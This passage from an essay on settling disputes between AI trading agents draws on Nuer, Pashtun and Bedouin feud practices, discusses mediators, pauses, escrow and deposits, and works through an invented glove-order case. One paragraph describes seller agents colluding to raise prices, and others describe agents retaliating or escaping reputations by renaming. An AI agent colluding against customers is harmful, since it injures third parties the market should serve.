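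| Feature | Example among people | Possible counterpart between agents | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted neutrality | Nuer chief from outside the dominant clan | Mediator that neither owner controls, chosen before any dispute | Players' vote on a mediator, by Tewolde and colleagues |
| Safe interval | Chief's homestead; Pashtun truce | Fixed period in which neither side retaliates | None of those described |
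| Payment in stages | Nuer instalments of cattle | Held money that moves as each part arrives | None of those described |
| Guarantors | Bedouin who pledges his honour | Deposit or guarantee from the owner or an insurer | Enforced contracts, by Tewolde and colleagues, but without a guarantor |
| Scripted way to yield | Chief's threat over the ox | Private answers to the mediator's proposal | Delegation, by Tewolde and colleagues |
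| Continuing ties | In-laws and shared pastures | Repeated trade under a lasting identity | Repeated play, by Tewolde and colleagues |

Neutrality was easier to check among the Nuer, who knew a chief's lineage. An agent's owner could set up a mediator under another company's name, or run ten mediators and let the other side choose among them. A mediator that runs on the same model as one of the disputants might also find that side's way of arguing more convincing. The owners could guard against these risks by naming a mediator when they first agree to trade, before either knows who will later have a complaint. The voting results are encouraging here, since in most of the games at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But those models were approving a short rule they could read in full, which is much easier than judging whether an organisation is honest.

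A safe interval could keep two programs from cancelling each other's orders within seconds and give their owners time to look at the records. The Nuer chief waited partly because grief and anger fade, but an agent's position does not soften just because a week has passed. The promise to pause has to cover everything the owner runs, because otherwise one copy of an agent could stop while twenty others go on retaliating. A buyer with a full freezer could also file a claim just to put pressure on a seller of fresh fish, who loses more from a two-day pause.

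Commercial systems have copied payment in stages more directly than any other feature of feud settlement, and agents may do it better than people. A Nuer family that had received twenty cattle had to trust that the rest would come, but a payment service can hold the whole sum from the start. Someone must still decide when each stage is complete, which brings back the problem of the dishonest checker. If the hold has a time limit, a buyer who finds a fault after the money is released is no longer protected.

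Guarantors are harder to reproduce because an agent has no honour to pledge. If a creditor published the equivalent of a black flag against an agent, the agent's owner could delete it and start another under a new name. A useful guarantor has to be a person or company that cannot discard its identity so easily. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) makes a related proposal for shared systems that can, among other things, attribute an agent's actions to its user.

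Copying also weakens deposits. Suppose an owner deposits $2,000, and copies of his agent make fifty deals at once, each leaving him $1,000 in debt. He can default on all of them, keep $50,000 and lose only the deposit. Each creditor, looking only at his own deal, would have thought the deposit was large enough. A Bedouin elder knew roughly how many promises he had already guaranteed, and a deposit system for agents would need a similar running total of debts across all the copies.

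If only the agent that signed the settlement owes the money, its owner can cancel the debt by shutting it down. If the owner owes the money, his power to shut it down becomes useful, because he can stop an agent that breaks the truce. He is then in a similar position to a killer's kin, who held the cattle and had their own reasons to end the quarrel. A court may also be able to reach him, which *The Agent Economy* leaves out in its point about suing agents. But a lawsuit is seldom worthwhile over a few hundred dollars, or when the owner is anonymous or in another country.

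It is less obvious that agents need a scripted way to yield, since they feel no shame. But a record of easy concessions could cost an agent's owner money. Later trading partners who see the record may make more claims, and an owner who reads that his agent gave way at once may replace it with a tougher one. A mediator could ask each side for a private answer to its proposal and announce only whether both had accepted. An agent that refused would then never learn whether the other had accepted.

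The electricity study instead used a formula that gave more weight to an agent that had moved towards the last proposal. If two agents both began 10 units away, one that had come within 5 got a weight of 2, and one that had come within 8 got 1.25. Conceding gave an agent more influence over the next proposal, but this did not persuade the agent guarding the reserves.

The threat of a curse would not work between AI agents. The Nuer family could use the chief's threat as an excuse to settle because people believed, or could plausibly claim to believe, that it was dangerous. An owner with access to an AI mediator could run it through thousands of practice disputes and find out whether it ever carried out its threats. Any pressure would need to have real consequences, such as an offer that expires or a fee that grows.

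The same openness could help a mediator that must be able to give up. Kydd objected to the model by Hörner and colleagues on the grounds that a person who wanted peace would not walk away from a dispute he could settle. The operator of an AI mediator could fix a rule for walking away, publish it and let others check that the program follows it. However, in the laboratory test by Casella and colleagues, the computer mediator followed a published plan and the players still fought as often as before.

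Continuing ties have the best experimental support, because repeated play with the same partner raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.59. Records of how a partner had treated others worked much less well. In the games with changing partners, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. If agents in real markets behaved this way, an owner would gain by regularly renaming his agent, even if it had an honest record. Markets could discourage renaming by limiting newcomers to small deals or asking them for larger deposits. An old name can also mislead, because the owner may have replaced the model behind it.

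Close ties between agents can also harm others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion among the main ways groups of agents can go wrong, along with conflict and failures to coordinate. Tewolde and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. Two sellers' agents that end a price war by agreeing to charge more harm their customers, much as two Pashtun families could settle a feud in a way that harmed a girl.

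### A dispute between two purchasing agents

An invented case shows how these pieces might fit together. A hospital and a small clinic each have an agent that buys supplies. The agents pool their monthly glove orders, which lowers the price from $24 to $20 a box. The hospital's agent pays the supplier, and the clinic's agent pays its share after delivery. One month, 100 of the clinic's 400 boxes are the wrong size, and the clinic's agent refuses to pay any of the $8,000 it owes. The hospital's agent responds by dropping the clinic from the next order, so the clinic will lose a $1,600 discount.

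Each agent is using self-help and can quickly escalate the dispute. The clinic's agent could post complaints about the hospital's agent wherever other buyers look for partners, and the hospital's agent could refuse all further dealings.

Suppose the two owners prepared for this when they started pooling orders. They named a mediation service that neither owns and both pay equally. Each deposited $2,000 with a payment company and accepted responsibility for anything signed by its agent or by any copy or replacement of that agent. When the clinic's agent files a complaint, a two-day pause begins. The clinic's agent places the $8,000 on hold with the payment company, and the hospital's agent puts the clinic back on the next order. Neither agent may post complaints or cancel anything else until the pause ends.

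The mediator, which is also an AI agent, first compares the stored messages. The clinic's agent had asked for size 8, meaning medium, but the hospital's agent had ordered large. Neither lied, and each can reasonably blame the other. As with the Nuer, who rarely denied what they had done, the facts are quick to establish and the argument is about who should bear the loss.

The mediator then talks to each agent alone. The clinic's agent reveals that the clinic is nearly out of gloves. The mediator keeps this to itself, because the hospital's agent could use it to demand more. The hospital's agent says that the surgical wards can use large gloves, and allows the mediator to use this in a proposal. A good mediator looks for such trades, as the AI that Hale and Gratch tested often did.

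The mediator proposes that the hospital take back the 100 boxes, that the clinic pay $6,000 for the other 300, and that the two share the $200 cost of moving the boxes. Under the proposal, neither side admits a mistake. Each agent answers in private, and both accept. Neither agent had to make the first offer, and each owner's records show that its agent accepted a neutral party's terms.

The payment company sends the hospital $6,000 at once and keeps the remaining $2,000 until the boxes are back in the hospital's warehouse. It then returns $1,900 to the clinic and gives the hospital $100 for the clinic's half of the transport. The hospital gets the full $2,000 if the clinic never hands the boxes over, and the clinic gets it back if the hospital never sends for them, so neither agent gains by breaking the agreement halfway.

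It is mainly the hold that keeps the clinic to the agreement. Suppose the clinic had only promised to pay the $6,000 at the end of the month. If it defaulted, it would lose its $2,000 deposit and $1,600 for every month in which it could not share orders. After two months it would have lost $5,200, less than the $6,000 it had kept, and after three months $6,800. The clinic would therefore keep its promise only if it expected to share orders for at least three more months. If it could immediately join another group of buyers under a new name, it would lose only the deposit and be $4,000 better off by defaulting.

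Other parts of the procedure could also fail. If the hospital secretly owned the mediation service, the clinic's agent would have told its opponent that the clinic is desperate for gloves. If the clinic shuts down its agent during the talks, an employee or another agent can carry on, because the $8,000 is still in the hold and the clinic is still responsible. But if the clinic were a shell company with no other assets, the hospital could recover no more than the hold and the deposit.

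The rule for what happens if the talks fail also matters, because it determines what each side can get by refusing. If the clinic automatically got the disputed $2,000 back when the pause ended, its agent would be $100 better off refusing the proposal than accepting it, at least if the hospital kept sharing orders. If the money went to the hospital, the hospital's agent would have a similar reason to refuse. The owners could instead agree to send the disputed sum to an arbitrator who charges each side $300. Refusing would then mean paying $300 for an uncertain result, so an agent that expected the arbitrator to split the $2,000 would do better to accept the mediator's terms.
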